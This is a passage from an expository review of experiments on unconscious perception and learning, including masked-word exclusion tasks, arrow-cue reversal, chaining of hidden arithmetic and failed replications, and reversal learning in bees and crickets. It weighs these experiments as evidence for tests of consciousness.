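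The theory can also accommodate a person who relates two objects but reports seeing neither. A smaller system in her brain might have integrated the information separately from the main system that produces her experience. Mudrik and colleagues say this integration would then be minimally conscious rather than unconscious, although she could not report it. So neither a machine that passes nor a person who succeeds while reporting no awareness would count against the theory. Someone who accepts the theory would have to examine how a machine's physical parts affect one another to find out whether it is conscious, and would learn little from its answer about the chessboard.

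## Changing a response when the situation changes

Someone who sees that a chessboard doesn't belong in an oven is using context to interpret a picture. Context can also change what a person should do. A French driver in England easily recognises roundabouts, which look much like those at home, but she has to go round them the other way. She has to change her policy, the rule that links a stimulus to a response.

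Many psychologists have thought that changing a response to suit a new situation requires consciousness, and that an unseen stimulus can only trigger responses a person already has. If they are right, an animal that quickly changes how it responds gives better evidence of experience than one that responds correctly under a fixed rule.

### Trying not to use a word

Debner and Jacoby (1994), in *Unconscious Perception*, flashed a five-letter word on a screen for 50 or 500 milliseconds, between two other words that masked it. After a short blank, participants saw the first three letters of a word and had to complete it. For example, "tab" could become "table", "tabby" or "taboo". In one half of the session, they had to use a flashed word if one fitted. In the other half, called an exclusion task, they could use any word except a flashed one.

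The table shows how often 20 students gave the critical word.

| Critical word | Told to use it | Told to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Not flashed | 34% | 34% |
| Flashed for 50 ms | 63% | 50% |
| Flashed for 500 ms | 96% | 10% |

The students understood the instruction, since they nearly always avoided words that stayed on the screen for half a second. But after a 50-millisecond flash, they gave the forbidden word half the time, compared with the 34% expected without a flash. Recognising the word would have led them to choose another one, so conscious recognition can't explain the increase.

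In most priming experiments, conscious and unconscious perception push responses in the same direction. Bengson and Hutchison (2007) point out that a few participants who saw the hidden word, or a few trials on which everyone saw it, could then produce the whole effect. In an exclusion task, conscious perception pushes responses in the opposite direction, which makes the effect of unconscious perception look smaller than it is.

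Debner and Jacoby also estimated how often each kind of perception occurred. Suppose that someone consciously perceives the word with probability C and that, when she does not, she still gives it with probability U. Then she gives the word with probability

C + U(1 − C) when told to use it, and U(1 − C) when told to avoid it.

C is the difference between the two. For the 50-millisecond flash, the group averages give C = 0.63 − 0.50 = 0.13, so U = 0.50/0.87, or about 0.57. Since students would have given the word 34% of the time anyway, the unconscious influence added about 23 percentage points. A researcher who had told students only to use the word would have subtracted 34% from 63% and concluded that they consciously saw 29% of the words, more than twice the better estimate of 13%.

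These formulas assume that conscious and unconscious perception are independent. They would give misleading results if, for example, the words students saw most clearly were also the most likely to influence them without awareness. The comparison of 50% with 34% does not depend on that assumption.

Debner and Jacoby divided people's attention in three further experiments. In the first, the word appeared for 150 milliseconds with a digit on either side, and people sometimes had to add the digits. Dividing attention lowered the estimate of conscious perception but left the unconscious influence unchanged, although the word was the same.

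A student who failed to avoid a word may still have been briefly aware of it. She may have glimpsed "table" and forgotten it by the time she answered. Debner and Jacoby accept that forgetting may contribute, and they don't think it very important to separate unconscious perception from unconscious memory, but the difference matters for a test of consciousness. Another possibility is that her impression of the word was too faint to make her reject it, which is how Phillips explains GY's failure to name the place where a patch had *not* appeared.

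### Arrows that stop pointing to the target

In an exclusion task, participants know the new rule because the experimenter has explained it. Travers, Frith and Shea (2017), in *Learning Rapidly about the Relevance of Visual Cues Requires Conscious Awareness*, used the arrowheads mentioned earlier to test whether people can learn about a change without being told. A double arrowhead appeared for 400 milliseconds in one half of the experiment and for 33 milliseconds in the other. A mask made of both arrowheads then covered it, and an X appeared to the left or right. Participants pressed the button on the same side as the X as fast as they could.

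In one block of 100 trials, the arrowhead pointed to the correct side 75% of the time. In another, it pointed to the wrong side 75% of the time. Nobody told participants when the blocks changed. Travers and colleagues calculated

cueing effect = response time when the arrowhead pointed away from the X − response time when it pointed towards it.

The effect is positive for someone who follows the arrowheads, zero for someone who ignores them, and negative for someone who has learned to expect the X on the opposite side.

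Among the 26 people analysed, visible arrowheads had a larger effect in the block where they were usually right than in the block where they were usually wrong (a Bayes factor of 52 for a difference). In the latter block, the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. Masked arrowheads had a small effect of about 9 milliseconds that did not detectably change between blocks (a Bayes factor of 3.3 for no difference). In a final check, participants named the direction of the masked arrowheads correctly on half the trials, the rate expected from guessing.

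Birch cites this experiment as evidence about rapid reversal learning, but people did not clearly reverse even when the arrowheads were visible. They may have learned only to disregard the arrowheads, or they may have learned to expect the X on the other side, and this expectation cancelled the arrowhead's automatic pull. Travers and colleagues did not observe in people the kind of reversal an animal makes when it switches from one odour to another.

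Their second experiment tested a subtler change by varying how often the arrowhead was correct: 50%, 69% or 88% of trials, in blocks of 33 to 38. Participants looked towards a target instead of pressing a button. Fourteen people had visible arrowheads and another 14 had masked ones, now lasting 49 milliseconds. People relied more on visible arrowheads when these were more reliable, and also on the trial immediately after a correct one. Masked arrowheads affected response times, but neither their reliability nor the previous trial altered the effect. The Bayes factors for no change were 21.6 and 20.6.

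These participants could tell the direction of masked arrowheads 65% of the time, with a d′ of 0.9, so some of them probably saw something. Travers and colleagues reply, reasonably, that partial awareness should have made learning easier, yet they found no learning. The above-chance accuracy also means that the arrowheads left a usable signal, which partly meets Michel's demand that unconscious processing have a fair chance.

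But the signal was still much weaker than with visible arrowheads, for which d′ was 4.0. People also had far more time to prepare with visible arrowheads. They moved their eyes before the target appeared on about 20% of trials with visible arrowheads, compared with 5% with masked ones. Part of the difference in learning may come from having 400 milliseconds to form an expectation and then find out that it was wrong.

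### Adapting to misleading cues without seeing them

Some earlier experiments seemed to show that people adapt to unseen cues. Bodner and colleagues found that masked words and numbers had less influence on people who received many misleading ones. Travers and colleagues object that most of these studies compared different groups, so nobody had to adapt to a change. When Bodner and Stalinski varied the cues' reliability within the same people, they found adaptation only in those who were also doing another task, which is odd if the adaptation was real learning.

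People might also adapt without any information about individual cues. Someone who receives many misleading cues will be slower and make more mistakes. She can notice that the task has become difficult and respond more cautiously, even though she has not seen any of the arrowheads.

To rule this out, experimenters mix two contexts from trial to trial. For example, hidden cues might usually be right when followed by one kind of mask and usually wrong when followed by another. Participants could not work out which cues to discount from a general feeling that the task is hard. Travers and colleagues describe the results as unsettled in their review. Heinemann, Kunde and Kiesel (2009) found no context-specific control with unseen cues, whereas Reuss, Desender, Kiesel and Kunde (2014) reported it. Schouppe and colleagues (2014) had inconsistent results within a single paper. Several studies found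 an effect on response times or on errors but not on both.

### Conscious goals and unseen stimuli

The effect of a hidden stimulus depends on what the person is trying to do. Naccache, Blandin and Dehaene (2002) found in *Unconscious Masked Priming Depends on Temporal Attention* that masked numbers, like the masked words mentioned earlier, influenced responses only if people were attending at the right moment.

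Reuss, Pohl and colleagues (2011), in *Follow the sign! Top-down contingent attentional capture of masked arrow cues*, used both visible and masked arrows. Only the visible ones shifted attention when the arrows were right half the time, but masked ones did too when the arrows were right 80% of the time. This seems to contradict Travers and colleagues, who found that the reliability of masked arrowheads made no difference. But Travers and colleagues point out that people in experiments like Reuss and Pohl's can learn from visible cues, or from instructions, how far to trust the masked ones. Their own experiments never mixed visible and masked arrowheads in the same block.

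Unseen stimuli can even inhibit a response. In a stop-signal task, people respond quickly to one stimulus unless a second one appears, which means they should stop. Van Gaal and colleagues reported in 2009 that stop signals could engage this inhibition even when they were masked so that people didn't see them. An unseen signal can do this only because the person has already learned that it means "stop".

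In *Nonconscious information can be identified as task-relevant but not prioritized*, Pedale, Fontan and colleagues (2022) varied the goal from trial to trial. Participants first saw a circle or a diamond, which indicated the relevant shape for that trial. A circle and a diamond then appeared in different quarters of the screen, hidden by continuous flash suppression. After 5 to 15 seconds, a pointer indicated one quarter, and participants said whether the relevant shape had been there.

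On trials where they reported seeing nothing, the 32 participants said yes 7.3 percentage points more often when the pointer indicated the relevant shape than when it indicated the other one. With equal numbers of both kinds of trial, that amounts to about 54% correct. Participants could partly tell which location went with the shape they had been asked to remember, so they had evidently stored more than just the two locations.

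Pedale and colleagues then hid the instructing shape as well, and in 26 new participants this goal-directed use of the hidden shapes disappeared. In a third experiment, they made the instruction visible again and scanned people's brains. Brain activity during the delay carried information about only the relevant shape when people saw the shapes, but about both shapes when they were hidden. So people could identify the relevant hidden shape at the end without having given it priority in memory.

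In the first experiment, participants rated their awareness only after the delay and the pointer question, so they could have forgotten a glimpse. Pedale and colleagues also discarded about 29% of the hidden trials because participants reported seeing something, which again raises the problem of selecting trials by visibility. It is harder to explain the loss of the effect in the second experiment by these problems, because both experiments had them.

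Most of these results make sense if a conscious goal can change what an unseen stimulus does, but an unseen stimulus can't easily set a new policy. A masked stop signal works under a policy the person already has. In the second experiment by Pedale and colleagues, the hidden shape would have had to determine which policy applied, and it did not. This also fits McCormick's earlier work on attention. According to *A Cue from the Unconscious*, he found that people could direct their attention to the opposite side of the screen from a cue at its edge only when they were aware of the cue.

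The most awkward exception is a 2008 experiment by Pessiglione and colleagues. Pressing a button after one masked symbol brought a reward, and pressing it after another brought a punishment. People saw neither symbol, but they learned to press more often after the rewarded one. Travers and colleagues suggest that the results differ because of what else people were conscious of. Pessiglione's participants knew whether they had pressed and what they had won or lost. A person who does not see an arrowhead also doesn't know that it made her expect the target on the left, so she can't tell that this expectation was wrong.

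Switching the rewarded and punished symbols halfway through Pessiglione's task would test this explanation. If people learned the original relation without seeing the symbols but then failed to adapt, the difficulty would be in changing a learned response. If they adapted about as fast as they had first learned, conscious feedback would be enough without awareness of the symbols.

As in contextual cueing, people may see every stimulus and still not notice the rule that connects them. In *The relation between implicit statistical learning and proactivity as revealed by EEG*, 22 of 48 people noticed which visible stimulus tended to come before a target, and changes in response times were associated with noticing this. Of the other 26, half still picked the right stimulus when made to guess, twice the rate expected by chance.

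### Bees and crickets that learn a new relation

A harnessed honeybee extends its proboscis, or tongue, when sugar water touches its antennae, and soon does the same for an odour that predicts sugar. To test reversal, experimenters first reward odour A and not odour B, then switch the two. According to Boitard, Devaud and colleagues (2015), in *GABAergic feedback signaling into the calyces of the mushroom bodies*, honeybees learn the switch efficiently. To do so, they need their mushroom bodies, a pair of structures that process sensory information and store memories.

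The training is short. In *Relationship between brain plasticity, learning and foraging performance in honey bees*, bees received each odour five times, with eight minutes between trials, and five more times after a switch one hour later. Bees in *Individual consistency in the learning abilities of honey bees* had the same number of trials but a break of only 30 minutes. In *Appetitive reversal learning differences of two honey bee subspecies*, bees received each odour six times in the first phase.

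Other invertebrates can learn two opposite rules and use each in its own setting. Menzel, Brembs and Giurfa (2007), in *Cognition in Invertebrates*, describe crickets that learned to expect water with one odour and salt solution with another in the light, and the reverse in the dark. Bumblebees learned to choose stripes tilted at 45° and avoid stripes tilted at 135° to reach a feeder, but to do the opposite to reach their nest.

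To solve such a problem, an animal has to treat "odour A in the light" differently from "odour A in the dark". It can't just add up separate values for the odour and the light. If light adds the same amount to both odours, the cricket will prefer the same odour in light and dark.

In *Features relevant to invertebrate sentience, part 3*, Schukraft counts this contextual learning as better evidence of experience than simple conditioning, because it lets an animal behave less rigidly. But a device could solve the cricket's problem with a table of four separately updated entries, one for each combination of odour and lighting. Some effects of context are simpler still. Pond snails that had learned to come up for air less often remembered this only when the water smelled as it had during training. Chemical surroundings affect how well even the nematode worm retains its habituation to a stimulus.

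For the closest human comparison, experimenters would hide the context and leave the other stimuli visible. Pedale and colleagues hid both the instruction and the shapes, so we cannot tell from their result whether people could learn the cricket's rule without seeing the context.

Bees can also learn something like the exclusion task. Menzel and colleagues describe honeybees that saw a sample at the entrance to a maze and learned to choose the option that differed from it. An experimenter could shorten or mask the sample until the bees stopped avoiding it. If they then chose the sample *more* often than untrained bees do, the sample would be influencing them against the rule, as the 50-millisecond words influenced the students. If they chose at chance, the result would be less informative, because the sample might have had no effect.

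### How a simple rule can reverse quickly

Bees reverse a learned response to odours after a handful of trials, whereas people did not adapt to masked arrowheads in 100. This difference does not show that the bees were conscious of the odours, because the tasks differed in other ways. A hungry bee gets sugar, a clear odour lasting several seconds and a long pause between trials, whereas the people got a brief arrowhead every few seconds and no reward. The people had also known since childhood what arrows mean, while the bee has to undo only what it learned an hour before.

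Animals also differ in how fast they learn anything, so a fast learner may reverse a response sooner without being any more flexible. This makes trial counts hard to compare between species, and also within a species. In *Brain energy metabolism as an underlying basis*, researchers separated honeybees into slow and fast learners.

A simple model shows how. Suppose that an animal stores one number for each odour, its value V, and after each presentation changes it by

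V → V + α(r − V),

where r is 1 if sugar came and 0 if it did not, and α is the learning rate. The animal prefers the odour with the higher value. Both values start at zero.

With α = 0.5, five rewarded presentations raise the value of A to 0.97, while B stays at 0. The experimenter then switches the rewards. After a single presentation of each odour, A has fallen to 0.48 and B has risen to 0.50, so the animal already prefers B. With α = 0.05, the same process is much slower:

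| | α = 0.5 | α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Presentations of A until its value passes 0.95 | 5 | 59 |
| Presentations of each odour after the switch until B's value is higher | 1 | 14 |

The fast animal reverses in one-fourteenth as many trials as the slow one, but it follows the same rule. Most of the difference in speed disappears when each animal's reversal is compared with its own original learning, because both animals reverse in about a fifth to a quarter as many trials as they first needed. The fast animal does not represent the reversal and stores only how good each odour has been. Experimenters can test whether an animal knows *what* an odour predicts by changing the value of that outcome.

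The model also makes the human result less decisive. Suppose, using invented rates, that a visible arrowhead changes its value at a rate of 0.05 and a masked one changes at one-twentieth of that rate because its signal is weaker. Over 100 trials, the visible arrowhead would complete more than 99% of the change and the masked one only 22%. The masked arrowhead would need about 920 trials to reach 90%. A 22% change in a 9-millisecond cueing effect is about 2 milliseconds, which is smaller than the standard error of the change measured in the first experiment by Travers and colleagues, about 4 milliseconds. The shorter blocks of the second experiment would have left even less time to learn. Travers and colleagues allow that unconscious learning may need more experience, and Birch notes that their results do not rule it out over thousands of trials.

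Repeated reversals would separate the possibilities better than a single one. With a fixed learning rate, the slow animal in the example would need 13 or 14 presentations of each odour every time the rewards switched. An animal that took 14 the first time and two by the tenth would have learned something about how often the rules change. People seem to do this with visible cues. Vossel and colleagues, whose task Travers and colleagues adapted, found that people's responses fitted a model that tracks both how reliable a cue is and how quickly that reliability is changing. A short program can adjust a learning rate in this way, so the ability alone would not establish experience. It would be stronger evidence if people lost the ability when the cues were masked, even after enough extra trials to make up for the weaker signal.

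## Putting known operations and facts to new use

Someone who can chop, fry and simmer can cook a soup she has never made before by putting those steps together in a new order. Dehaene and Naccache (2001), in *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness*, proposed that people need consciousness to combine mental operations in ways they have not practised, to keep information active after a stimulus has gone, and to start an intentional action. They called this part of their paper more speculative than the rest.

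Their main evidence about new combinations was a version of the Stroop task. The word GREEN or RED appeared before a coloured target, and people classified the target's colour. When the word named the wrong colour on 75% of trials, people who saw the word learned to expect the other colour and became faster on mismatching trials than on matching ones. When a mask hid the word, people remained faster on matching trials. This evidence has since weakened. In a lecture given eight years later, *L'inconscient cognitif et la profondeur des opérations subliminales* (2009), Dehaene noted that researchers no longer considered an earlier experiment of this kind conclusive. The task is also closer to learning to distrust a familiar cue than to combining known operations to make something new.

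### Why new combinations should need a shared workspace

According to Dehaene and Naccache, the brain can run a series of operations unconsciously if evolution, development or practice has already built a pathway connecting the systems that perform them. The difficulty of the computation doesn't matter. Recognising a face takes an enormous amount of processing, but the brain has specialised circuits for it. Subtracting 8 from 21 takes very little computation, but most people have to do it consciously.

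The brain has no dedicated pathway for a new combination of operations. It could in principle connect every system directly to every other, but 20 systems would need 190 connections, and something would still have to determine where each system sends its result on a particular occasion. If all 20 connect to one shared workspace, 20 connections are enough, and the workspace can hold a result and pass it to whichever system the task requires next. *A spiking neural architecture for conscious chaining of mental operations* (Chateau-Laurent, Eliasmith and Thill, 2020) describes a model of this built from simulated neurons. Information that enters the model's workspace can persist and go to different processors in turn, while other information has only brief, local effects. Dehaene (2026) still describes the workspace as having limited capacity, with only one coalition of processors sending its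 output there at a time.

This explains why a flexible brain would need something like a workspace, but not why using it should involve experience. A telephone exchange also connects any caller to any other, presumably without experiencing anything. Linking the workspace to consciousness requires evidence that people lose the ability to form new combinations when they are unaware of the pieces.

Such evidence can concern the brain's ability to apply prepared steps to a hidden stimulus, or the much harder ability to let that stimulus determine which steps it performs. In a masked number experiment, people may consciously prepare a series of steps, such as "read the number, compare it with five, press a key", and the brain may then apply them to the hidden number. *The Flexibility of Nonconsciously Deployed Cognitive Processes* attributes this interpretation to Dehaene and colleagues.

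### Adding two and comparing with five

In *The cognitive architecture for chaining of two mental operations* (2009), Sackur and Dehaene tested whether people could apply two prepared steps in sequence to a masked digit. Participants had to answer even if they saw nothing. In different tasks, they named the digit, added or subtracted two, compared it with five, or did the calculation and then compared the result with five.

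Participants did better than chance on each single operation but were at chance when they had to chain two. They could do both steps when the digit was visible.

A chained task is easy to score wrongly, because people can often get the right answer by skipping the first step. Suppose that the instruction is to add two and compare the result with five:

| Digit shown | Result of adding two | Correct answer | Answer from comparing the original digit |
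|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | Smaller | Smaller |
| 4 | 6 | Larger | Smaller |
| 6 | 8 | Larger | Larger |

Someone who forgot to add would still be right for two of the three digits, so only the 4 shows whether she used the sum. Sackur and Dehaene found signs of a similar shortcut even with visible digits, where the comparison seems to start with the original digit before the addition has finished. In his lecture, Dehaene therefore plots performance on the chained task with hidden digits only for trials where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

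Scoring at chance on those trials does not quite prove that no chaining took place. People can compare a hidden digit with five when that is the only operation, so if the brain had made that comparison automatically, they should have scored below chance. Weak chaining might have raised their score to chance.

*How Awareness Changes the Relative Weights of Evidence During Human Decision-Making* raises a more serious objection. A person doing a single operation can guess from whatever evidence she has, however little. In a chained task, the second operation might start only once the evidence for the first reaches a threshold, and a masked digit may never provide that much. The brain would then be set up to do the same two steps with masked and visible digits, but with masked digits it would not get past the first.

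How much a weak signal should impair chaining depends on which steps it makes unreliable. Suppose a hidden digit allows a participant to complete one step on 10% of trials, and she guesses between two answers on the rest. She will be right on 55% of trials. If a second step is equally unreliable, she will complete both on only 1% of trials and score 50.5%. Her advantage over chance is then a tenth as large, so an experimenter would need about a hundred times as many trials to detect it. But if she only has difficulty reading the digit, the second step should work normally once she has the result of the first, and she should still score about 55%.

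The experiment would be more convincing if people could do each step equally well with a hidden and a visible digit, but could chain the steps only with the visible one. Chaining is hard even in good conditions. *The cost of serially chaining two cognitive operations* (Fan, Singh and colleagues, 2011) reports that chaining takes longer than doing two unconnected tasks one after the other, so it may be among the first abilities to fail when any part of the process becomes less reliable.

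### Hidden instructions to add

In 2012, Ric and Muller reported that a masked instruction could lead people to add masked digits, which should have been even harder. Their French participants saw a masked instruction to "add" or "represent", followed by two masked digits. They then said whether a visible target was a letter or a number. After the hidden instruction to add and the hidden digits 2 and 3, they responded faster to a 5. The brain would have had to select the operation, keep it active until the digits arrived and then add them, all without awareness.

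In *No Evidence for Unconscious Initiation and Following of Arithmetic Rules*, Tal and Mudrik (2024) repeated this study in English, following a plan that reviewers had approved before data collection. The word "add" or "feel" appeared for 30 milliseconds. Two digits followed for 20 milliseconds, then a mask for 1,200 milliseconds, then the visible letter or number.

In the first of two experiments, the researchers adjusted the contrast for each person so that the hidden stimuli were as strong as possible without becoming visible, and after every trial participants rated what they had seen. The second experiment followed the original more closely, with no contrast adjustment and no ratings during the main task. The effect size here is partial eta squared, the proportion of the relevant variation in response times that the effect explains.

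| Study | People analysed | Trials per person | Effect size | Bayes factor for an effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ric and Muller, third experiment | 32 | 112 | 0.16 | Not calculated |
| Tal and Mudrik, first experiment | 126 | 336 | 0.002 | 0.139 |
| Tal and Mudrik, second experiment | 126 | 336 | Below 0.001 | 0.153 |

Each new experiment was large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting an effect of 0.04, a quarter of the original effect. With both groups combined, the data favoured no effect by about eight to one.

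Tal and Mudrik had to test 269 people in the first experiment to get 126 usable participants. Excluding so many people would cast doubt on a positive result, but it is less of a problem for a null one, and including more of them did not change the conclusion.

The second experiment partly addresses the objection that masking may have left no signal. On trials where participants later said they saw nothing, they identified the instruction correctly 58% of the time and the digits 53% of the time. Some information got through, and participants may have had some awareness of it, but they responded no faster to the sum.

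The average could hide opposite effects if some people respond faster to the sum and others more slowly. The title of a 2025 paper on this problem gives its conclusion: *Individual differences do not mask effects of unconscious processing*.

Tal and Mudrik say they don't know which step failed. The brain may have been unable to follow the hidden instruction, add the hidden digits, or keep the sum active for more than a second. The last possibility is a concern because, as Dehaene and Naccache note, the effects of masked stimuli usually disappear within a few hundred milliseconds.

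Other experiments suggest that people can do something like arithmetic on hidden numbers when the instruction is conscious. Van Opstal et al. (2011) asked participants whether the mean or the sum of four visible digits was above a reference value. Four masked digits appeared first, and all of them influenced the answer. Each large digit could have pushed the person towards "larger" and each small one towards "smaller", with the pushes adding up, so the brain did not need to calculate a sum and pass it to another operation. A more recent paper, *Unconscious Integration of Categorical Relationship of Two Subliminal Numbers*, reports that people can also combine two hidden numbers according to how each compares with five. This task also doesn't require the brain to choose a new series of operations, only to relate two simple judgements.

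### Hidden phrases and equations

The best-known claim of this kind comes from Sklar et al. (2012), who used continuous flash suppression. In their reading experiments, a phrase such as "black eye" appeared above or below the centre of the screen, and participants pressed a key as soon as they could tell where it was. Phrases that made no sense, such as "I ironed coffee", became visible sooner than sensible ones. In the arithmetic experiments, an equation such as 9 − 3 − 4 stayed hidden for up to two seconds. Participants then named a visible number faster if it was the answer to a subtraction, but not to an addition.

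The reading result, which depends on breakthrough times, has failed to replicate. Rabagliati, Heyman and Moors (2020) summarise a set of replications, published by Rabagliati and others in 2018, that repeatedly failed to find any effect of the meaning of words or phrases. The look of the text did affect breakthrough times, including the length of a word and how familiar its writing system was.

Visual differences can create a false effect of meaning even when the result replicates. Rabagliati and colleagues demonstrate this with an experiment on sound symbolism, in which a puffy or spiky shape contained the word "bubu" or "kiki". These are the average times, in seconds, that each combination took to become visible:

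| Shape | "bubu" | "kiki" |
|---|---|---|
| Puffy | 3.48 | 3.81 |
| Spiky | 3.42 | 3.65 |

"Bubu" appeared sooner than "kiki" inside both the puffy and the spiky shape. The difference was slightly larger inside the puffy shape, and only for that reason did the matching combinations (puffy "bubu" and spiky "kiki") appear sooner on average than the others, at 3.565 seconds compared with 3.615. This advantage would seem to suggest that the brain matches sounds to shapes before the person sees them, but the matching effect was 0.05 standard deviations, compared with 0.30 and 0.22 for the difference between the words.

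More participants would not solve this problem, because they would all see the same four pictures. An experimenter needs many different words and shapes. Rabagliati and colleagues don't rule out a real effect, because an earlier experiment found a small one. That experiment used letters whose sounds participants had just learned, and it varied which letter went with which sound. The researchers still think language processing without awareness is unlikely.

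Moors and Hesselmann reanalysed the arithmetic data in 2018, allowing for differences between the numbers that people had to name. They still found some evidence of priming, but it was generally weak. They also tested the claimed difference between subtraction and addition directly, and the data did not support it. If people solve a hidden equation, numbers close to the answer should be easier to name than distant ones, as in other experiments on number priming, but they did not find this pattern.

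A larger replication by Karpinski, Briggs and Yale found an effect for addition but not subtraction, the opposite of the original result. Moors and Hesselmann replied in 2019 that even the addition effect depended on choices in the analysis. An unconscious ability to calculate should not appear only for subtraction in one version of an experiment and only for addition in another, so the two positive results do not support each other well.

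A simpler experiment adds to the doubt. Handschack, Rothkirch and colleagues (2023), in *No effect of attentional modulation by spatial cueing*, used continuous flash suppression to hide one digit for 200 milliseconds before a visible number that people compared with five. The hidden digit had no detectable influence, whether or not participants were attending to its location. If the brain cannot use the size of a single suppressed digit, it is unlikely to solve an equation containing three suppressed digits. But visible digits did not produce normal priming either, as people were slower when the two numbers were on the same side of five. The task may therefore not be a good measure of what the brain registers.

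Some combinations of two words have better support. *Windows of Integration Hypothesis Revisited* describes an experiment in which a hidden adjective appeared with "very" or "not", and brain responses suggested that people combined the two. For longer combinations, it is harder to rule out separate effects of each word. In another study, people were better at finding the word that goes with "pine", "crab" and "sauce" ("apple") after seeing the same three words masked. Each hidden word could have made "apple" slightly easier to think of without the brain relating the three to one another.

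### The same hidden word in harder decisions

Comparing all these studies is difficult because they hide different stimuli in different ways. Remiszewski, Łacny and colleagues (2026), in *Is it possible to make unconscious inferences?*, kept the presentation the same and varied only what people had to do with the hidden word. Forty Polish speakers made 20 decisions of each of three kinds:

- **Simple.** Participants read that they would learn whether Edward is stupid or clever. They then saw "Edward is", followed by the masked word, and decided whether to recommend hiring him.
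- **With context.** Mary wants to hire a physicist, or else an accountant. The masked word gives John's profession, and participants decide whether she should hire him.
- **With inference.** Mary wants someone with a science degree, or else someone with experience of office work. The masked word is again "physicist" or "accountant", so participants also have to use what they know about these jobs.

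They chose correctly on 58% of the simple decisions and 54% of those with context. On decisions that required inference, they were not reliably above chance.

We would expect this pattern if people needed consciousness to use information flexibly, and the simple decisions show that the masked words had an effect. But the differences between conditions are less certain than they look. Forty people each made 20 decisions, so each percentage is based on 800 answers and has a standard error of about 1.8 points if the answers are independent. The difference between 58% and 54% is then only about 1.6 times its own standard error. If people's true accuracy with inference were 52%, an experiment of this size would distinguish it from chance only about one time in five.

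The middle condition may also require less integration than it seems. When John suits the job, the masked word is one participants have just read. A repeated word is easier to process, and this might be enough to make "yes" feel right. Similarly, "physicist" and "science degree" are associated in memory, so even success in the hardest condition would not prove that someone had reasoned from one to the other. An experimenter could test this by sometimes asking for someone who is *not* a physicist, so that a feeling of familiarity would favour the wrong answer.

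### Linking two things through a third

Someone who sees Anna with Ben on Monday and Ben with Carla on Tuesday may guess that Anna and Carla know each other, without having seen them together. In 2012, Thomas Reber, Luechinger, Boesiger and Henke reported that people can form such links between masked words. Participants received hidden pairs such as "winter" with "red" and, separately, "red" with "computer". About a minute later, they judged whether two visible words went together in meaning. The hidden pairs influenced their judgements of "winter" and "computer", which had never appeared together. Activity in the hippocampus, a structure important for remembering events, was higher when the hidden pairs shared a word.

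In a related study, *Integrating Events Across Levels of Consciousness*, one group saw hidden word pairs (A with B) and then visible pairs (B with C). Participants responded faster to these visible pairs than to pairs containing no word from the hidden ones. The paper interprets this as evidence that the brain stored A and B as separate parts that it could reuse. If it had stored the pair as a single unit, B alone should not have brought it back. But ordinary priming by B could also explain the faster responses, so whether people treat A and C as related is more important evidence.

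Even a link between A and C does not require reasoning. If "winter" activates "red" and "red" activates "computer", activation could spread from the first word to the third. The brain would not have to choose an operation or pass a result to it, which would explain why hidden word pairs can be linked even if hidden calculations cannot be chained.

A stricter test would use relations where a shared item does not always justify a conclusion. If Anna is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Carla, then Anna is taller than Carla. But if Anna and Carla are both taller than Ben, we can't tell which of them is taller. Spreading activation would link Anna and Carla in both cases, whereas someone who had used the relations would pick Anna as the taller only in the first.

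Evidence from amnesia seems to suggest the opposite. In 1996, Paul Reber, Knowlton and Squire taught people to predict rain or sunshine from combinations of cards, each only a partly reliable clue. Patients with amnesia learned to predict about as well as other people, but did much worse than them when they had to use what they had learned in a different way. Someone who understands how the cards relate to the weather can reason backwards, from rain to the cards that probably came before it.

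These patients consciously saw the cards and consciously chose an answer, but they could not remember the training as other people do. Their difficulty therefore does not show that flexible knowledge depends on awareness of the stimuli. Flexible knowledge may instead depend on the kind of memory that the hippocampus supports.

Katharina Henke, an author of the 2012 study, developed this idea in a model published in 2010. Memory systems are traditionally divided into conscious ones, for facts and events, and unconscious ones, for skills and habits. Henke divides them by how they process information:

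- The hippocampus and connected areas quickly form flexible associations between separate items.
- Other systems slowly form rigid associations through repetition, as when someone learns a skill.
- A third group quickly stores single items, or several items fused into one, which can later seem familiar or be easier to process.

On this model, a person can form a flexible memory after one experience without being conscious of what she is learning. The amnesic patients could learn the cards slowly through repetition but could not use the system that forms flexible associations. In the masked word experiments, that system would have worked without awareness.

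If Henke is right, flexible use of a memory would be evidence of a working hippocampus, or something similar, rather than of conscious experience. The main uncertainty is whether the effects of masked pairs are real and last as long as reported. Effects of other masked stimuli usually fade within a second, but *Windows of Integration Hypothesis Revisited* mentions a study in which hidden pairs affected responses 15 to 25 minutes later. Dehaene and Naccache can accept a lasting trace, because they distinguish changes in the connections between neurons from information that remains active. But they would still have to explain how an unseen pair can form a flexible link. Replications by other research groups, as large as Tal and Mudrik's, would help to settle whether the effects are real.

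### The general dispute about unconscious abilities

The psychologist Ran Hassin, who worked on the hidden-equation research, went much further in 2013, arguing that unconscious processes can perform every fundamental, high-level function that conscious processes can. He reasoned partly that conscious processing has very limited capacity, while people have many goals to pursue at once, so evolution and practice should favour the ability to pursue some of them unconsciously.

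Hesselmann and Moors replied in 2015, in a paper whose title begins "Definitely maybe", that the evidence was not strong enough to support a claim as general as Hassin's. They had good reason to be cautious about the work on hidden phrases and equations, and later failures to replicate that work have made Hassin's position harder to defend.

Hassin's claim is nevertheless difficult to refute, because he claims only that unconscious processes *can* do these things. One secure demonstration would show that unconscious addition can happen, but even a hundred experiments in which people failed to add masked digits would not show that it is impossible. His argument from usefulness is weaker, since many abilities would be useful to animals that never evolved them.

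The dispute also covers cases where people are aware of the information but not of how they use it. In an experiment that Dehaene discusses in his lecture, people read descriptions of four cars, each listing four or twelve features. Some then thought about their choice for four minutes, while others solved anagrams. With twelve features, those who had solved anagrams chose better. Dijksterhuis and colleagues concluded that unconscious thought is better suited to complex decisions.

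Dehaene objects that everyone had consciously studied the cars first, and that the anagrams may have left people some chance to think about the cars. The distracted group may also have done no better than people who choose immediately. In that case, long deliberation made choices worse and unconscious thought did not improve them. He still finds it plausible that people can weigh many features at once without thinking about each, just as they can estimate the average size of many objects at a glance. He thinks consciousness is needed when one operation has to use the result of another.

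Behavioural tests could still be useful even if Hassin's claim is true, because Birch's facilitation hypothesis requires only that conscious perception makes an ability easier. If people needed thousands of trials to add two unseen numbers but only one attempt to add visible ones, an animal that solved a new problem at its first attempt would provide some evidence of experience.

### Working for a reward that has lost its value

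An animal can also put known facts to new use when it decides whether to act. In a procedure called outcome devaluation, a rat first learns to press a lever for sugar pellets. Later, the rat eats the pellets in a different cage and the experimenter makes it ill, so it no longer likes them. The experimenter then returns the rat to the lever. If it presses less, it seems to have combined two facts it learned separately: the lever produces pellets, and the pellets are now unpleasant.

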